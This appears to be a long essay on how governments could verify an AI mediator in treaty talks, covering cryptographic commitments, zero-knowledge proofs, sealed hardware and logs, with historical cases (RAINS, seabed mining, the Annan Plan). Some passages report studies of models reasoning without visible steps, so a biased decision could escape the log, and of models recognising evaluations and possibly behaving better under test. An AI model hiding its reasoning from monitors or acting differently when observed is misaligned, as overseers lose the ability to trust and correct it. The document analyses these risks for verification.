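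*Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski, 2023) builds the commitment from arithmetic with remainders. Everyone agrees on a large prime number q, keeps only the remainder after dividing by q, and knows two randomly drawn numbers, g and h. To lock in a binary digit, B picks a secret exponent ρ and publishes g^ρ for a 0 or h^ρ for a 1. B would write its payoff from failed talks, 10, in binary as 1010 and lock in each digit separately.

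Suppose q = 7, g = 2 and h = 4, and B publishes a 4. B may have locked in a 0, since 2² = 4, or a 1, since 4¹ = 4, so A learns nothing. But with numbers this small, B can work out both exponents and cheat by later revealing whichever it prefers. With a very large prime, finding both would mean solving the discrete logarithm problem, which cryptographers believe is infeasible for ordinary computers.

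A government with a large quantum computer could solve this problem and change its own figures. It still couldn't read its rival's, because a published 4 fits either digit however much computing power the reader has. This is the better weakness to have, since states need to keep some secrets for decades, while a government could cheat this way only during the talks.

A commitment proves that B did not change its figures, but not that they are true. B could commit to a false payoff of 22 points, and the commitment would work just as well. As long as B keeps the commitment closed, A also can't tell whether the mediator used the figures inside it.

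### Calculating on figures that nobody can read

Canetti and colleagues retell a story about Goethe, who wanted to know what a publisher would pay for the right to print one of his poems. He gave his lawyer a secret minimum price and asked the publisher for a bid. The lawyer told the publisher the price, so the publisher could bid exactly that. A mediator that holds both sides' figures could likewise reveal either side's figure to the other.

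Secure multi-party computation removes the lawyer, because neither state's computer ever holds the other side's figures in readable form.

In one version, each state splits every figure into random-looking parts. Suppose the computers keep only the last two digits of every sum. B splits its 10 into 73 and 37, which add up to 110, which leaves 10. It sends the 73 to A's computer and keeps the 37. A splits its 20 into 55 and 65, keeps the 55 and sends B the 65. A's computer adds 55 and 73 to get 28, and B's adds 65 and 37 to get 2. These results add up to 30, the sum of the two payoffs, though A's computer received only the 73 from B, which could have been part of any number. Multiplying, which the Nash product requires, takes extra rounds of messages.

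If the computers revealed that sum, A could subtract its own 20 and learn B's figure. So they must also hide intermediate results and reveal only the settlement.

Cryptography cannot hide what a side can infer from the settlement itself. A knows the rule and its own points, so when it sees that B got 80% of the inspection issue under the Nash rule, it can work out that B values winning on inspections exactly as much as what B gains from sanctions relief compared with failed talks. In the example, both are worth 30 points.

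The method has been used outside the laboratory. Canetti and colleagues mention a Danish auction of sugar beet growing allowances that used cryptography to protect bidders' privacy. In versions built to withstand cheating, each state can be confident that the settlement follows from the figures both sides entered, but its rival can still enter false ones. Canetti and colleagues also say that hiding the parties' figures without a mediator gives each party more possible moves, which weakens the guarantees about how they will behave. For instance, a state that sees the result first might cut the connection before its rival can see it.

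### Proving the result without showing the figures

A mediator can use a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In the simplest example from Canetti and colleagues, a seller commits to a hidden price and a buyer names the most she would pay. If the price is higher, the seller proves that it is, and the buyer never learns the price. Canetti and colleagues show that the designer of any rule can commit to it without revealing it, prove that it has certain properties, and later prove that the outcome followed from it.

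Rival states would usually want a public rule applied to hidden figures, a case that earlier research covers. The mediator would publish the settlement with a proof that, given the figures each state locked in at the start, no other agreement has a higher product of the two states' gains. Each state could check the proof without seeing the other's figures.

These guarantees hold only if certain well-studied problems really are hard to solve, and if the cheater neither has enormous computing power nor makes an extremely lucky guess. A mediator between states, unlike most auctioneers, has to worry about the computing power of intelligence agencies. Honest use takes little computing power, and Canetti and colleagues say that a smartwatch could run their simple examples.

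A zero-knowledge proof doesn't stop the mediator, which has read everything, from leaking information. The proof also can't show that B told the truth. For some rules, a designer can prove that honesty is each side's best policy. A designer can't prove this for the Nash rule, because it rewards a state for hiding its caution.

A zero-knowledge proof also needs an exact statement to prove, such as "This draft maximises the product of gains." "This draft responds fairly to both delegations' criticism" is not exact enough, so these proofs can verify little of a procedural broker's work beyond its clerical tasks.

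These methods are also slow for language models. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) reports that running a language model under cryptographic protection takes hundreds of seconds per token (a word or part of one). At 200 seconds per token, a 4,000-token draft treaty would take about nine days.

### A jointly approved model in sealed hardware

*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) proposes using a capable model as the trusted third party. The parties agree on the model, its instructions, and its permitted inputs and outputs. In a toy case, two millionaires want to know which of them is richer without revealing their wealth. Each enters a number, and the model may answer only "first" or "second". It keeps no memory afterwards.

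A mediator for A and B could work in much the same way. Each government would send its real limits, encrypted, to a language model on a sealed computer. The model would look for terms both could accept and report either a possible deal or no deal. The computer would then delete everything. Unlike a formula, the model could read a sentence such as "we can accept lower missile ceilings if inspectors stay away from the submarine base."

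Even yes-or-no answers reveal a government's limit if the other government can keep asking. By changing its offer each time, A could find B's limit on a 100-point scale to within a point in seven tries. So the governments would have to cap the number of submissions, perhaps at one each.

They also need to know what is running on the sealed computer. Some chips can isolate a program from everyone, including the computer's owner, and can produce an attestation, which is cryptographic evidence of which program they are running. A sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip calculates a fingerprint, or hash, of the program, and signs the two together with a secret key that its maker built in:

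attestation = Sign(Hash(program), random number)

A checks the signature with the maker's public key and compares the fingerprint with that of the program both sides approved. The random number shows that the attestation is new.

Duddu and He built a working version for private questions about documents and databases, though not for mediation. Their system also signs fingerprints of the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), its instructions, each party's input and the output. In a mediation, a government could use these signatures to confirm that the approved model produced the draft from the approved instructions and the figures both sides locked in. In earlier benchmarks, such hardware slowed computation by less than 7%, which makes it far more practical than cryptography alone.

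The governments have to trust whoever made the chips. Duddu and He's prototype uses Intel and Nvidia hardware and accepts any attestation signed with the makers' keys. A rival of the United States would probably suspect that Washington could obtain those keys. The governments could run the same model on two computers with chips from different countries and compare the drafts, but this works only if the output is exactly reproducible.

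Information can also leak through side channels, such as the time a calculation takes or the power it uses. Longer answers take longer to write, so response time can reveal an answer's length. Duddu and He fixed this leak by making every answer take the same time, but they did not address attacks on the hardware itself.

More important, an attestation identifies the model but doesn't show that it is fair. Shumailov and colleagues say that their guarantees are heuristic and weaker than those of cryptography, and that keeping models free of bias remains a challenge. Delegations have jointly examined computer models before, as in the talks on seabed mining, but an expert could follow the equations in those models. Nobody can find a bias towards B by reading billions of weights.

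Full attestation in practice requires an open model, one whose weights both governments hold. This helps each government inspect the model, but also lets it practise on its own copy. Its staff could try ten thousand ways of describing its security needs and submit the one that wins the most concessions. Shumailov and colleagues mention this risk as a reason open models may not be preferable.

The output is also much less restricted than in the millionaires' case. A treaty needs thousands of words, any of which might reveal something B said in confidence. Duddu and He found that a model in sealed hardware could still leak secrets through its answers. They trained their model to resist such leaks and added a second model that checks each answer and rewrites it if necessary. They tested this on models with 7 to 9 billion weights, which is small by current standards.

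A system that keeps no memory is suited to answering once, but revising a single text for three weeks requires all the earlier comments. The system would have to reload them before each revision, and both governments would have to check that it had reloaded the right ones.

Sealed hardware seems most useful for turning each side's words into figures. Ordinary code could then apply the formula. Shumailov and colleagues found that a similar division of labour worked better when they tested Gemini 1.5 Flash, now an old model, on checking colourings of small networks. The model checked them correctly only 35% of the time, but it wrote correct code to do the checking more often than that.

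### What a log can show

A procedural broker has no formula to test, but it can keep a record. Each entry can include a fingerprint of the previous one, so nobody can change an old entry without also changing every later one. If both governments keep copies of the fingerprints, they can detect tampering even in entries they aren't allowed to read.

A can then check who spoke first, how long each delegation had, and whether the mediator had the same instructions for both. A can also check whether both sides received each draft at the same time, which didn't happen at Camp David. A sceptical member of parliament could make these checks without any expertise.

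Treatment that looks equal in the log may still be unequal in practice. If the mediator writes in A's language and gives both sides twelve hours to reply, B may spend half that time on translation. But the governments can foresee this and bargain over it.

The log is much less useful for judging the wording of drafts. As the missile example showed, the same opening text and complaints can lead to very different drafts. A could see from the log which draft the mediator wrote, but would have no standard for saying that it should have written a different one.

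A could ask the mediator to rerun its revision a thousand times, using the same text and comments, and A would score the resulting drafts. If the draft A received was worse for it than 990 of the reruns, something probably went wrong. If B made its comments in private, the reruns would have to run on sealed hardware that reported only where the real draft ranked. Even then, A would learn only whether the draft was typical of that model, and not whether the model was biased towards B, because the same bias would affect the reruns.

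Private meetings are even harder to verify. A can read its own conversations with the mediator but not B's, so it can't tell whether the mediator told B that A's threats were a bluff. The governments could let an outside auditor read everything, but they'd have to agree on an auditor, which is roughly the problem they had choosing a human mediator.

The log could include the reasoning that many language models write out before they answer, but that reasoning may be incomplete. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. One of its tests, described in a Chinese news article, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), measured how hard a maths problem a model could solve without writing down any steps. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong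 competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for earlier models. A mediator would need far less reasoning than that to decide to favour B on inspections, so the decision might not appear in the log.

### Swapping the names

The governments can test a language model for bias much as they would test a formula, by swapping the parties' names. They write a transcript of a negotiation, ask the model for a draft, then swap the names throughout and ask again. If the state that cares most about missiles gets 65 points when it is called A and 61 when it is called B, the model favours the name A by four points.

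One pair of drafts proves little because the output varies. If results typically differ by about five points from run to run, 400 runs under each arrangement of names would measure the gap between the two arrangements to within about 0.7 points. A computer can easily do this, but no human mediator could mediate the same dispute 800 times with no memory of the previous attempts.

With real states, though, a name is only one of many clues to a country's identity. A transcript that mentions missiles, sanctions and a particular strait identifies both countries even if their names are changed. Swapping every clue would change the facts of the dispute, for example by making the sanctioned country the one that imposes the sanctions.

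The test also misses biases triggered by something other than a name. A mediator that copes badly with unfamiliar cultural styles, as the models tested by Yun and colleagues did, would treat a delegation differently because of how it argued. It would still treat each set of arguments the same way after the names were swapped.

The model may also recognise that it is being tested. In 96% of runs in one AISI test before release, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be under evaluation, 凤凰网 reports. A model that suspects a test could be more even-handed than it would be in real talks. Transcripts with swapped names may be especially easy to recognise as tests, because the facts don't fit the names.

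A model can consider the possibility of a test without behaving differently because of it, but there is some evidence of an effect on behaviour. In 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, readings of the model's internal activity connected its awareness of a test with a concrete choice. The blogger cheema (2026) discusses that figure in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* and complains that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of the effect's size, or even its direction. Both would matter a great deal to two governments. They could ignore the effect if, for example, awareness of a test made the model half a point fairer.

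The delegations could make the distinction matter less by testing the system during the talks. Each time they asked for a revision, the system would produce two, one with the real names and one with the names swapped. A random draw would decide which one the delegations received, with any swapped names corrected. A model biased towards B would then have to favour it without being told which version counted. The facts might still give the answer away, so I would not rely on this test alone.

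Ordinary software can also behave well only during tests, as Volkswagen's did when it detected an emissions test. But inspectors who have the source code can find the instruction responsible. A mediator that uses a formula in ordinary code has this advantage, and loses it if a language model supplies the utilities.

### What a mediator may need to hide

Secrecy can be the reason mediation works, even though it also seems to hinder verification in ways that better technology might reduce. *Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) finds that a mediator can prevent just as many wars as an arbitrator with the power to enforce its decisions, provided the mediator withholds information.

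In one model, two states dispute a prize, and each knows privately whether it is strong or weak. Suppose the prize is worth 100, war would destroy a fifth of it, and each state is equally likely to be strong or weak. Two states of equal strength would get 40 each from a war. If a strong state fought a weak one, the strong state would get 64 and the weak one 16. A strong state that doesn't know its opponent's strength expects an average of 52 from war, so it refuses an equal split of 50.

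The best arbitrator asks each state in private how strong it is. If one reports being strong and the other weak, the strong one gets about 60% of the prize. If both report being weak, they split it equally. If both report being strong, the arbitrator lets them fight 57% of the time and otherwise splits the prize equally. Without that risk of war, every weak state would claim to be strong. The overall chance of war is about 14%.

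A mediator can't impose the arbitrator's 60, and a strong state that knows its opponent is weak would refuse it, because it expects 64 from war. So when a strong state faces a weak one, the mediator recommends 64 for the strong state about 69% of the time and an equal split the other 31%, which averages 60. The mediator also recommends equal splits to pairs of strong states, so a strong state that receives one can't tell which kind of opponent it faces. The chance that the opponent is weak is five in twelve, which makes war worth exactly 50, so the state gains nothing by refusing.

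The chance of war is the same 14%. If the two states instead told each other their strength directly, the chance would be about 21% under the best honest arrangement.

Suppose A's parliament demands the full record before it votes. If A is strong and B is weak, A learns this from the record and turns down its 50. The mediator would then do no better than direct talks, and B would have more reason to lie because it would expect this. Publishing the record after both sides have signed would be safer, but A might then look for an excuse to break the treaty.

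The mediator can still disclose its method. In the model, the states know exactly how it chooses its recommendations, including the odds, and it has to hide only each state's report and the random draw. Canetti and colleagues' proofs cover rules that involve chance, and can show that a draw was conducted honestly while revealing only its result. A mediator that computes its recommendations could therefore publish its rule, keep the reports secret and still prove that it followed the rule.

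A procedural broker that holds private meetings has the same secrets, but it has no rule of this kind that it could prove it followed. It could open all its meetings to both sides, as the World Trade Organization does with communications between disputants, but in this model it would lose the benefit of confidentiality.

The result requires a mediator that can commit to walking away from two strong states, even though both would prefer a settlement worth 50 to a war worth 40. Without that commitment, Hörner and colleagues say, mediation may be no better than direct talks. A program in sealed hardware could quit more easily than a human diplomat, but the governments could restart it the next morning. The type of secret also matters, since other researchers found that private meetings had no advantage when states were uncertain about each other's costs of war but not about who would win.

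### Checking a draft at home

Each government can also have its own AI examine any draft the mediator sends. A's system can score the draft against A's real preferences, look for definitions that would let B hide missiles, and search for changes that would help A without hurting B much. A doesn't have to show anyone its figures or trust the mediator's hardware. The check works the same way whether the draft came from a formula or a procedure.

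Kirill Dmitriev, a Russian presidential envoy, said at a Sberbank conference in November 2026 that he asks a chatbot to rework a possible peace agreement so that it better reflects Russia's position (Фургалец, *Представитель Путина признался, что привлекает ИИ к работе над мирными соглашениями*, 2026). He gave the example of asking how to strengthen the document's arguments on matters that worry Moscow. He also told journalists that nobody could rely on AI alone and that its output always needed checking (Glas Srpske, *Dmitrijev*, 2026).

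Dmitriev was describing an advocate's tool, not an audit. If A asks its AI how a draft could serve A better, it will get a list of demands even if the draft is fair. A would learn more by asking whether the terms match the published rule, or whether the draft is worth more to A than the previous one. A's system can protect A from signing a bad deal, but it can't calculate how much B gained without guessing B's preferences, so it can't establish that the mediator was impartial.

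The main checks compare as follows.

| What A wants to check | Computed settlement | Procedure |
|---|---|---|
| The mediator followed the agreed rules | Repeat the calculation, or check a zero-knowledge proof if B's figures are secret | Read turn order, time and instructions in the log |
| The parties' names made no difference | Swap the labels; the result must swap exactly | Swap the names over hundreds of runs; the model may recognise the test |
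| B did not change what it submitted | Commitment | Log with linked fingerprints |
| B told the truth | No direct check | No direct check |
| The approved model produced the draft | Attested hardware, if a language model estimates the utilities | Attested hardware |
| Nobody steered the terms | Inspect the rule and the list of issues; estimated utilities remain open to doubt | Compare the draft with reruns, which can't reveal a constant bias |
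| A's secrets stayed secret | Multi-party computation, apart from what the settlement reveals | Sealed hardware, apart from side channels and what the drafts reveal |
| The deal is good for A | A's own AI and experts | A's own AI and experts |

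## How states have treated computed and mediator-written proposals

In the 1990s, European governments negotiating limits on air pollution used a computer model to calculate how far each country should cut its emissions. Their experts examined the inputs closely and the negotiators accepted the results as a guide, but many governments then signed much looser limits than the model had calculated.

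### How RAINS turned national data into national cuts

Sulphur from a power station can fall as acid rain hundreds of kilometres away, in another country. In 1985 European governments agreed on a first cut of 30% for every country. According to *Use of the RAINS model in acid rain negotiations in Europe*, they did so without a model that combined pollution, damage and cost. A uniform cut is easy to explain, but it ignores where the pollution lands and what it costs to remove.

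Researchers at IIASA, an institute near Vienna, built RAINS (Regional Acidification Information and Simulation) to take both into account. Scientific bodies from the United States, the Soviet Union and ten other countries had founded the institute in 1972, so it belonged to neither side of the Cold War.

*Modelling Transboundary Air Pollution* (Førsund 1999) describes the calculation. For each country, the program uses a forecast of energy use to estimate what the country would emit in a future year. It then lists ways to reduce those emissions, such as burning low-sulphur coal or cleaning the exhaust gas, and ranks them by cost per tonne of emissions cut. This gives a cost curve that gets steeper as the country runs out of cheap measures.

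The program also needs to know where the pollution goes. Measurements and weather records give the share of each country's emissions that lands in each of about 700 squares on a map of Europe, each 150 kilometres wide. The program then looks for the cheapest combination of national emissions that keeps every square within a target. It minimises

c₁(e₁) + c₂(e₂) + … + c_N(e_N)

on condition that, in every square j,

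a₁ⱼe₁ + a₂ⱼe₂ + … + a_Nⱼe_N + bⱼ ≤ dⱼ

Here eᵢ is country i's emissions, cᵢ is the cost of reducing them to that level, and aᵢⱼ is the share of them that lands in square j. For each square, bⱼ is the pollution from outside the model and dⱼ is the target.

The cheapest plan for Europe often requires a country to make expensive emission cuts. Suppose removing a tonne of sulphur costs €600 in one country, where half of it would have landed on a vulnerable forest, and €300 in another, where only a tenth would have. Keeping a tonne off the forest costs €1,200 in the first country and €3,000 in the second, so the program chooses cuts in the first.

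Scientists estimated each ecosystem's critical load, the most acid it can absorb without significant long-term damage. Europe could not reduce pollution to that level in every square, so the governments needed a fair way to set less strict targets. They chose gap closure, an idea of the Norwegian meteorologist Anton Eliassen. Under this method, the gap between the pollution a square received in a base year and its critical load is reduced by the same percentage in every square. If a square received 100 units and its critical load is 20, the gap is 80, and closing 60% of it gives a target of 52 units.

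The calculations for the Oslo Protocol of 1994 used 60%, with 1980 as the base year. Førsund credits the model and the critical loads with the first international agreement in which countries accepted substantially different cuts in the same pollutant. The protocol still accommodated reluctant governments. Britain accepted an 80% cut, but only by 2010, with interim cuts of 50% in 2000 and 70% in 2005.

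Equal percentages could be defined in several ways. *The Compensation Mechanism in the RAINS Model* (Førsund and Wolfgang, 2001) describes how the modellers measured the gap first in pollution, then in the area of unprotected ecosystems, and finally in the average excess across all the ecosystems in a square. These definitions can set different targets for the same square, much as the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules give different terms for the same dispute. The governments changed the definition when its faults became awkward, without ever proving that one was right.

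### What governments did with the Gothenburg numbers

The next treaty, the Gothenburg Protocol of 1999, set 2010 emission ceilings for four pollutants. The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) ran the negotiations. UNECE's *Integrated Assessment Modelling* (1998) shows that much of the data came from the governments themselves. Ten members of the European Community supplied their own energy forecasts. Italy supplied one too, but the modellers left it out because it was inconsistent. National experts corrected the figures for farm animals, fuel use and past emissions, and IIASA used the corrections that were well documented.

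These corrections could greatly affect other countries. After the official data had closed, Slovak experts reported that their country's most sensitive ecosystems could tolerate more acid than they had thought. UNECE's *Integrated Assessment Modelling* (1999) reports that using the new figure would lower the sulphur cut required of Poland from 76% to 65%. A second model, at Imperial College London, gave similar results, so the governments did not have to rely on IIASA's calculations alone. They could not use either model to check whether the Slovak experts were right about the ecosystems.

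Two grid squares in southern Norway had targets that no feasible set of cuts could meet, and IIASA at first ignored them. Førsund and Wolfgang report that the Norwegian environment ministry then asked for other model runs to find more reasonable targets. The scenario that the negotiators eventually used required closing 85% of the gap in acidity in some Norwegian squares and 95% in the rest of Europe.

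That scenario, called G5/2, became the guide for the talks in January 1999. The negotiators adopted it on the understanding that its environmental targets and national ceilings were not binding.

Experts from two governments objected to the results. A French expert found simulating policies with RAINS enlightening but doubted that anyone should use it to find the best policy. He called the gap closure targets arbitrary and too strict, given how uncertain the data were. Several colleagues replied that part of his evidence was out of date. A Belgian expert complained that the program might be biased against small countries and that some of the measures it required could cost more than they were worth.

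IIASA tested the Belgian complaint by capping the cost of any single measure. If Belgium and a few other countries did less and nobody made up for it, Europe would save 9% but miss some of its targets. If other countries made up the difference, its costs would rise by almost 40%. Sparing Belgium a cut of 17,000 tonnes of nitrogen oxides meant cutting 419,000 tonnes in places further from the problem. This was useful work for a mediator because it gave the Belgian expert a proper answer and let everyone else see what a concession would cost.

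The governments then signed their ceilings. The table gives sulphur dioxide for 2010, in thousands of tonnes. The first two columns of figures come from UNECE. The signed ceilings come from the copies of the protocol published by Uradni list (2004), Slovenia's official gazette, and, for Belgium, by the Dutch government site Overheid.nl (2005).

| Country | Expected under existing laws and plans | Computed in G5/2 | Signed |
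|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 90 | 60 | 55 |
| Netherlands | 73 | 50 | 50 |
| Czech Republic | 366 | 283 | 283 |
| Belgium | 193 | 76 | 106 |
| United Kingdom | 980 | 499 | 625 |
| Germany | 581 | 463 | 550 |
| France | 448 | 219 | 400 |
| Poland | 1,397 | 722 | 1,397 |
| Romania | 594 | 148 | 918 |
| European Community | 4,687 | 3,349 | 4,059 |

The Netherlands and the Czech Republic signed for ceilings that matched the computed ones to the nearest thousand tonnes, which suggests that they took them from the model. Denmark signed for a ceiling slightly lower than the computed one. Britain and Belgium moved about three-quarters of the way from their existing plans to the computed ceiling, Germany about a quarter, and France about a fifth. The European Community as a whole moved 47% of the way. Poland signed for a ceiling equal to what the modellers expected it to emit anyway, and Romania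 signed for one 50% higher than its own expected emissions.

Poland and Romania later emitted so much less than their loose ceilings allowed that the limits probably had little effect on them. In preliminary figures for 2010, the European Environment Agency put Poland's emissions at 970,000 tonnes and Romania's at 372,000. The loose ceilings only partly explain the gap, because other laws and the closure of old factories also reduced emissions in those years.

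It is hard to say how much the model changed, because nobody knows what the governments would have signed without it. The wealthier members of the European Community might have made most of these cuts under their own laws. The strongest evidence that the model had an effect is the change from a single percentage for all countries in 1985 to very different national ceilings in the 1990s. Førsund also points out that countries paid more than short-term self-interest would predict and received no side payments for it.

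### A cheapest plan is not a fair bargain

The governments chose an environmental target, and the RAINS program calculated the lowest total cost of meeting it. Unlike Nash's bargaining solution, the program did not account for what each country would get if the talks failed, and it did not divide the gains.

The gap closure principle treats squares on a map equally, but countries bear the costs, so the burden was very uneven. Under G5/2, Belgium would have paid €886 million a year on top of its existing plans, or nearly €90 a person. Germany would have paid about €19 a person. Finland would have paid nothing extra, while the area of its ecosystems receiving too much acid would have fallen from 1.18 million hectares to 0.76 million. Belgium would have had cleaner air too, but any bargaining rule based on each side's gains would have taken a difference like that into account.

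In the missile example, such a rule would pick the deal with the highest point total, (60, 70), even if A could get 62 by walking away. RAINS could at least add up costs sensibly, because they were all in euros.

The Gothenburg talks are weak evidence about whether governments would accept a Nash solution. Several governments agreed to much smaller emission cuts than the plan had computed, but the plan did not guarantee that each of them would be better off. A formula with that guarantee might have won more support, though Poland might still have rejected it in favour of a target that cost nothing to meet.

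### The MIT model and the price of seabed mining

The Third United Nations Conference on the Law of the Sea, which ran from 1973 to 1982, had to decide what mining companies would pay for taking metals from the deep seabed. The seabed beyond national waters was to be the common heritage of mankind, and an international authority would collect the money. Nobody had mined it commercially, so delegates were arguing about hypothetical profits.

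A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology led by J.D. Nyhart published a cost model of such a mine in 1978. *A Pioneer Deep Ocean Mining Venture* (Nyhart, Triantafyllou and colleagues, 1984) describes a later version. The model divides the project into parts, including exploration, the mining ship, transport, processing and waste disposal, and estimates what each would cost to build and run. It then estimates revenue from metal prices, subtracts taxes and the payments required by the treaty, and calculates the return on the investment. The user can change the prices, the length of delays or the treaty terms and recalculate the return.

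In *Getting to Yes*, Fisher and Ury describe what happened when delegates tried this. India, speaking for developing countries, had proposed an initial fee of $60 million per mining site, and the United States wanted no initial fee. The model showed that a company would have to pay India's fee five years before it earned anything, which would make mining almost impossible. If investors wanted a 15% annual return, for example, the company would have to earn about $121 million to cover the $60 million fee. The Indian delegate said he would reconsider. But the model also showed that companies could afford some initial fee, although the mining companies had led the Americans to believe otherwise. The United States changed its position too.

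Delegations had some reason to be suspicious of the model, since it came from an American university and the US Commerce and State Departments paid for the 1984 version. Several things seem to have outweighed this. Anyone could buy the original 240-page report for ten dollars, so a delegation could look up an assumption it disliked. The MIT team had no seat in the talks. Perhaps most persuasively, the model's results had embarrassed the American delegation as well as the Indian one.

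Delegates also met the modellers in person. Tommy Koh of Singapore chaired the group negotiating the financial terms and later the whole conference. In lecture notes, he credits non-governmental organisations with bringing independent experts to meet delegates. Quaker and Methodist organisers arranged such meetings away from the formal sessions, and delegates could ask basic questions there without having them held against their governments.

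In *The computer as mediator*, Sebenius (1982) studied four negotiations that used models, including this one. He found that a model that appears independent and credible can do several of a mediator's jobs, such as suggesting joint gains and giving the parties a neutral way to test proposals. It can also help delegates save face, because lowering a demand on the evidence of a calculation is easier to explain at home than conceding to a rival.

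Koh drafted proposals, and delegations could use the model to see how each would affect a mining project. The treaty they produced lets a company pay either 5% of the value of its metals for ten years and 12% after that, or a smaller charge plus a share of its profits that rises as the project becomes more profitable. The model did not choose these terms, and no program had a definition of fairness from which to derive the numbers. The calculations narrowed the argument to terms under which somebody might actually mine, and the delegates bargained over the rest.

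### Who held the pen in 1975

The same conference also had a mediator's draft. By its 1975 session in Geneva, delegations had submitted so many competing proposals that they had no common text to discuss. The conference president, Hamilton Shirley Amerasinghe of Sri Lanka, asked the chairman of each of the three main committees to write a single text on that committee's subjects. The chairmen handed out these texts, together called the informal single negotiating text, as the session ended.

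The text was informal, so it committed no government and did not replace anyone's proposal. It still changed the talks a good deal, because a delegation that wanted something different now had to gather support for an amendment, while one that liked the text could wait. Critics complained that the next version favored coastal states at the expense of countries with little or no coastline.

Each chairman had wide discretion over his part of the text, and in 1977 Paul Engo of Cameroon, who chaired the seabed committee, used it badly. Jens Evensen of Norway had led long consultations on seabed mining and produced a compromise, which Engo changed substantially in private before issuing the new text. The American delegation called the result unacceptable and talked of reconsidering its participation in the conference.

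The delegations kept the single text but adopted a rule in 1978 that nobody could revise it on his own initiative. Any change had to come out of the negotiations and have widespread support. A group of officers, the collegium, took joint responsibility for revisions. According to Koh, it met every week in 1981 and 1982 and took all its decisions by consensus. Two governments using an AI mediator could copy the 1978 rule quite directly by letting the system suggest revisions but requiring both delegations to agree before any entered the text. This would remove much of the mediator's power to choose among possible outcomes, though it would be slower.

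The conference adopted the treaty in April 1982 by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. The United States voted against it, and President Reagan announced in July that his government would not sign. The Canadian delegate Beesley nevertheless called the conference "a smashing success" in *The Negotiating Strategy of UNCLOS III*. The publisher's description of Sebenius's *Negotiating the Law of the Sea* (1984) credits the bargaining with a sophisticated agreement on the finances of mining, which the Americans rejected with the rest of the treaty. One of their main objections was that the new seabed authority's voting system gave them too little influence, and a better estimate of mining costs would not have resolved that objection. *The computer as mediator* had already warned that a model may be irrelevant where the negotiators' values or ideologies clash.

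A further agreement in 1994 met many of the American objections. It dropped most of the detailed payments that Koh's group had worked out and set general principles instead, including that payments should be fair to both the company and the authority. The authority went back to MIT for help deciding what was fair, and Roth, Field and colleagues built it a new model of mining payments, described in *Development of an Economic Model* (2019).

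MIT (2022) listed what a fair system should achieve: enough revenue for the authority, no advantage or disadvantage compared with mining on land, and enough profit to justify the investment. It told delegates that any of the payment systems under discussion could be designed to meet those aims once they had decided how much of each they wanted. In *Financial Payment System for Deep Sea Mining of Polymetallic Nodules*, Roth, Kirchain and Moore (2023) addressed the problem that companies pay different rates of tax in the countries that sponsor them, so equal payments to the authority may not treat them equally. States have had a respected model for most of five decades but still have to decide what they want from it. They were still negotiating the mining regulations in early 2026, as Berman, Owley and Broad describe in *Using International Law to Protect Marine Biodiversity from Deep-Sea Mining*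 (2026).

### The Annan Plan for Cyprus

Cyprus has been divided since 1974, when Turkish troops occupied the north of the island after a coup backed by Greece's military government. In November 2002, UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan proposed a federation of a Greek Cypriot and a Turkish Cypriot state, and he revised the plan several times as the two sides criticised it. During these revisions, the plan was much like a single negotiating text.

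In February 2004 the two sides gave Annan the unusual power to fill in the gaps in the text himself if they still disagreed after negotiating, first with each other and then with Greece and Turkey present. The text would then go straight to a referendum in each community. They did still disagree, so Annan issued the final version on 31 March, and the leaders never signed it.

The vote took place 24 days later. Among Turkish Cypriots, 65% voted yes. Among Greek Cypriots, 76% voted no, so the plan failed.

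One explanation of the Greek Cypriot vote is that the terms were bad for Greek Cypriots, especially on security. Thousands of Turkish soldiers would have stayed for years, and a small contingent possibly for good. Turkey would have kept the right it claimed under a 1960 treaty to intervene on the island. Many refugees would not have got their houses back. Greek Cypriots would have had to dissolve their existing state at once, while most of Turkey's withdrawal would have come later.

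Others point to the European Union, which Cyprus was due to join on 1 May, a week after the vote, whether or not it was reunited. Greek Cypriots could therefore reject the plan, still become members, and hope to bargain later from a stronger position. Turkish Cypriots could expect to remain outside the Union in practice if the plan failed. In the missile example, the equivalent of the Greek Cypriots' position would be A's payoff from failed talks rising from 20 to 66 shortly before A had to vote on a deal worth 65.

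A third explanation is leadership. The Greek Cypriot president, Tassos Papadopoulos, urged voters in an emotional television address to reject the plan, and the largest party, which had long favoured reunification, eventually opposed it too. Voters had little more than three weeks to judge a settlement that came with thousands of pages of draft laws, so their politicians' advice probably influenced them a lot.

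Greek Cypriot critics also objected to how Annan had used his discretion over the final text. Turkish diplomats had submitted a list of last demands, and the critics said Annan had granted nearly all of them to get Turkey's agreement while assuming that Greek Cypriots would agree. Annan later told the Security Council that Greek Cypriots had rejected the solution itself, but Papadopoulos replied that they had rejected only this particular plan.

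These explanations are compatible, and a single vote can't show how much each one mattered. EU membership meant that Greek Cypriots had little to lose by voting no, but it doesn't explain why so many disliked the plan. Resentment of an outside author can't fully explain the dislike either, because the Turkish Cypriots accepted a text by the same author, against the advice of their veteran leader, Rauf Denktash. Greek Cypriots seem most likely to have disliked the plan because of its security terms, and to have felt free to reject it because of the EU.

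The February 2004 arrangement probably also made a no vote more likely. At Camp David in 1978, Sadat and Begin had to sign the text, which gave each a reason to defend it. Papadopoulos had promised only to hold a referendum. Once Annan had filled in the gaps, Papadopoulos could campaign against the result as somebody else's work. An AI mediator with the power to complete a treaty would let every leader do the same, whether the mediator filled the gaps with a formula or with its own judgement.

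### Pollution, mining and missiles

A and B could not simply copy the European talks. Hostility between governments was not in itself an obstacle there, since the 1979 air pollution convention had members from both sides of the Iron Curtain, but those members were not fighting over sulphur. They could also check much of the data without each other's help. For example, a monitoring station in Norway measures the pollution that falls there, regardless of what a government further south reports. The terms B would accept cannot be measured independently in this way.

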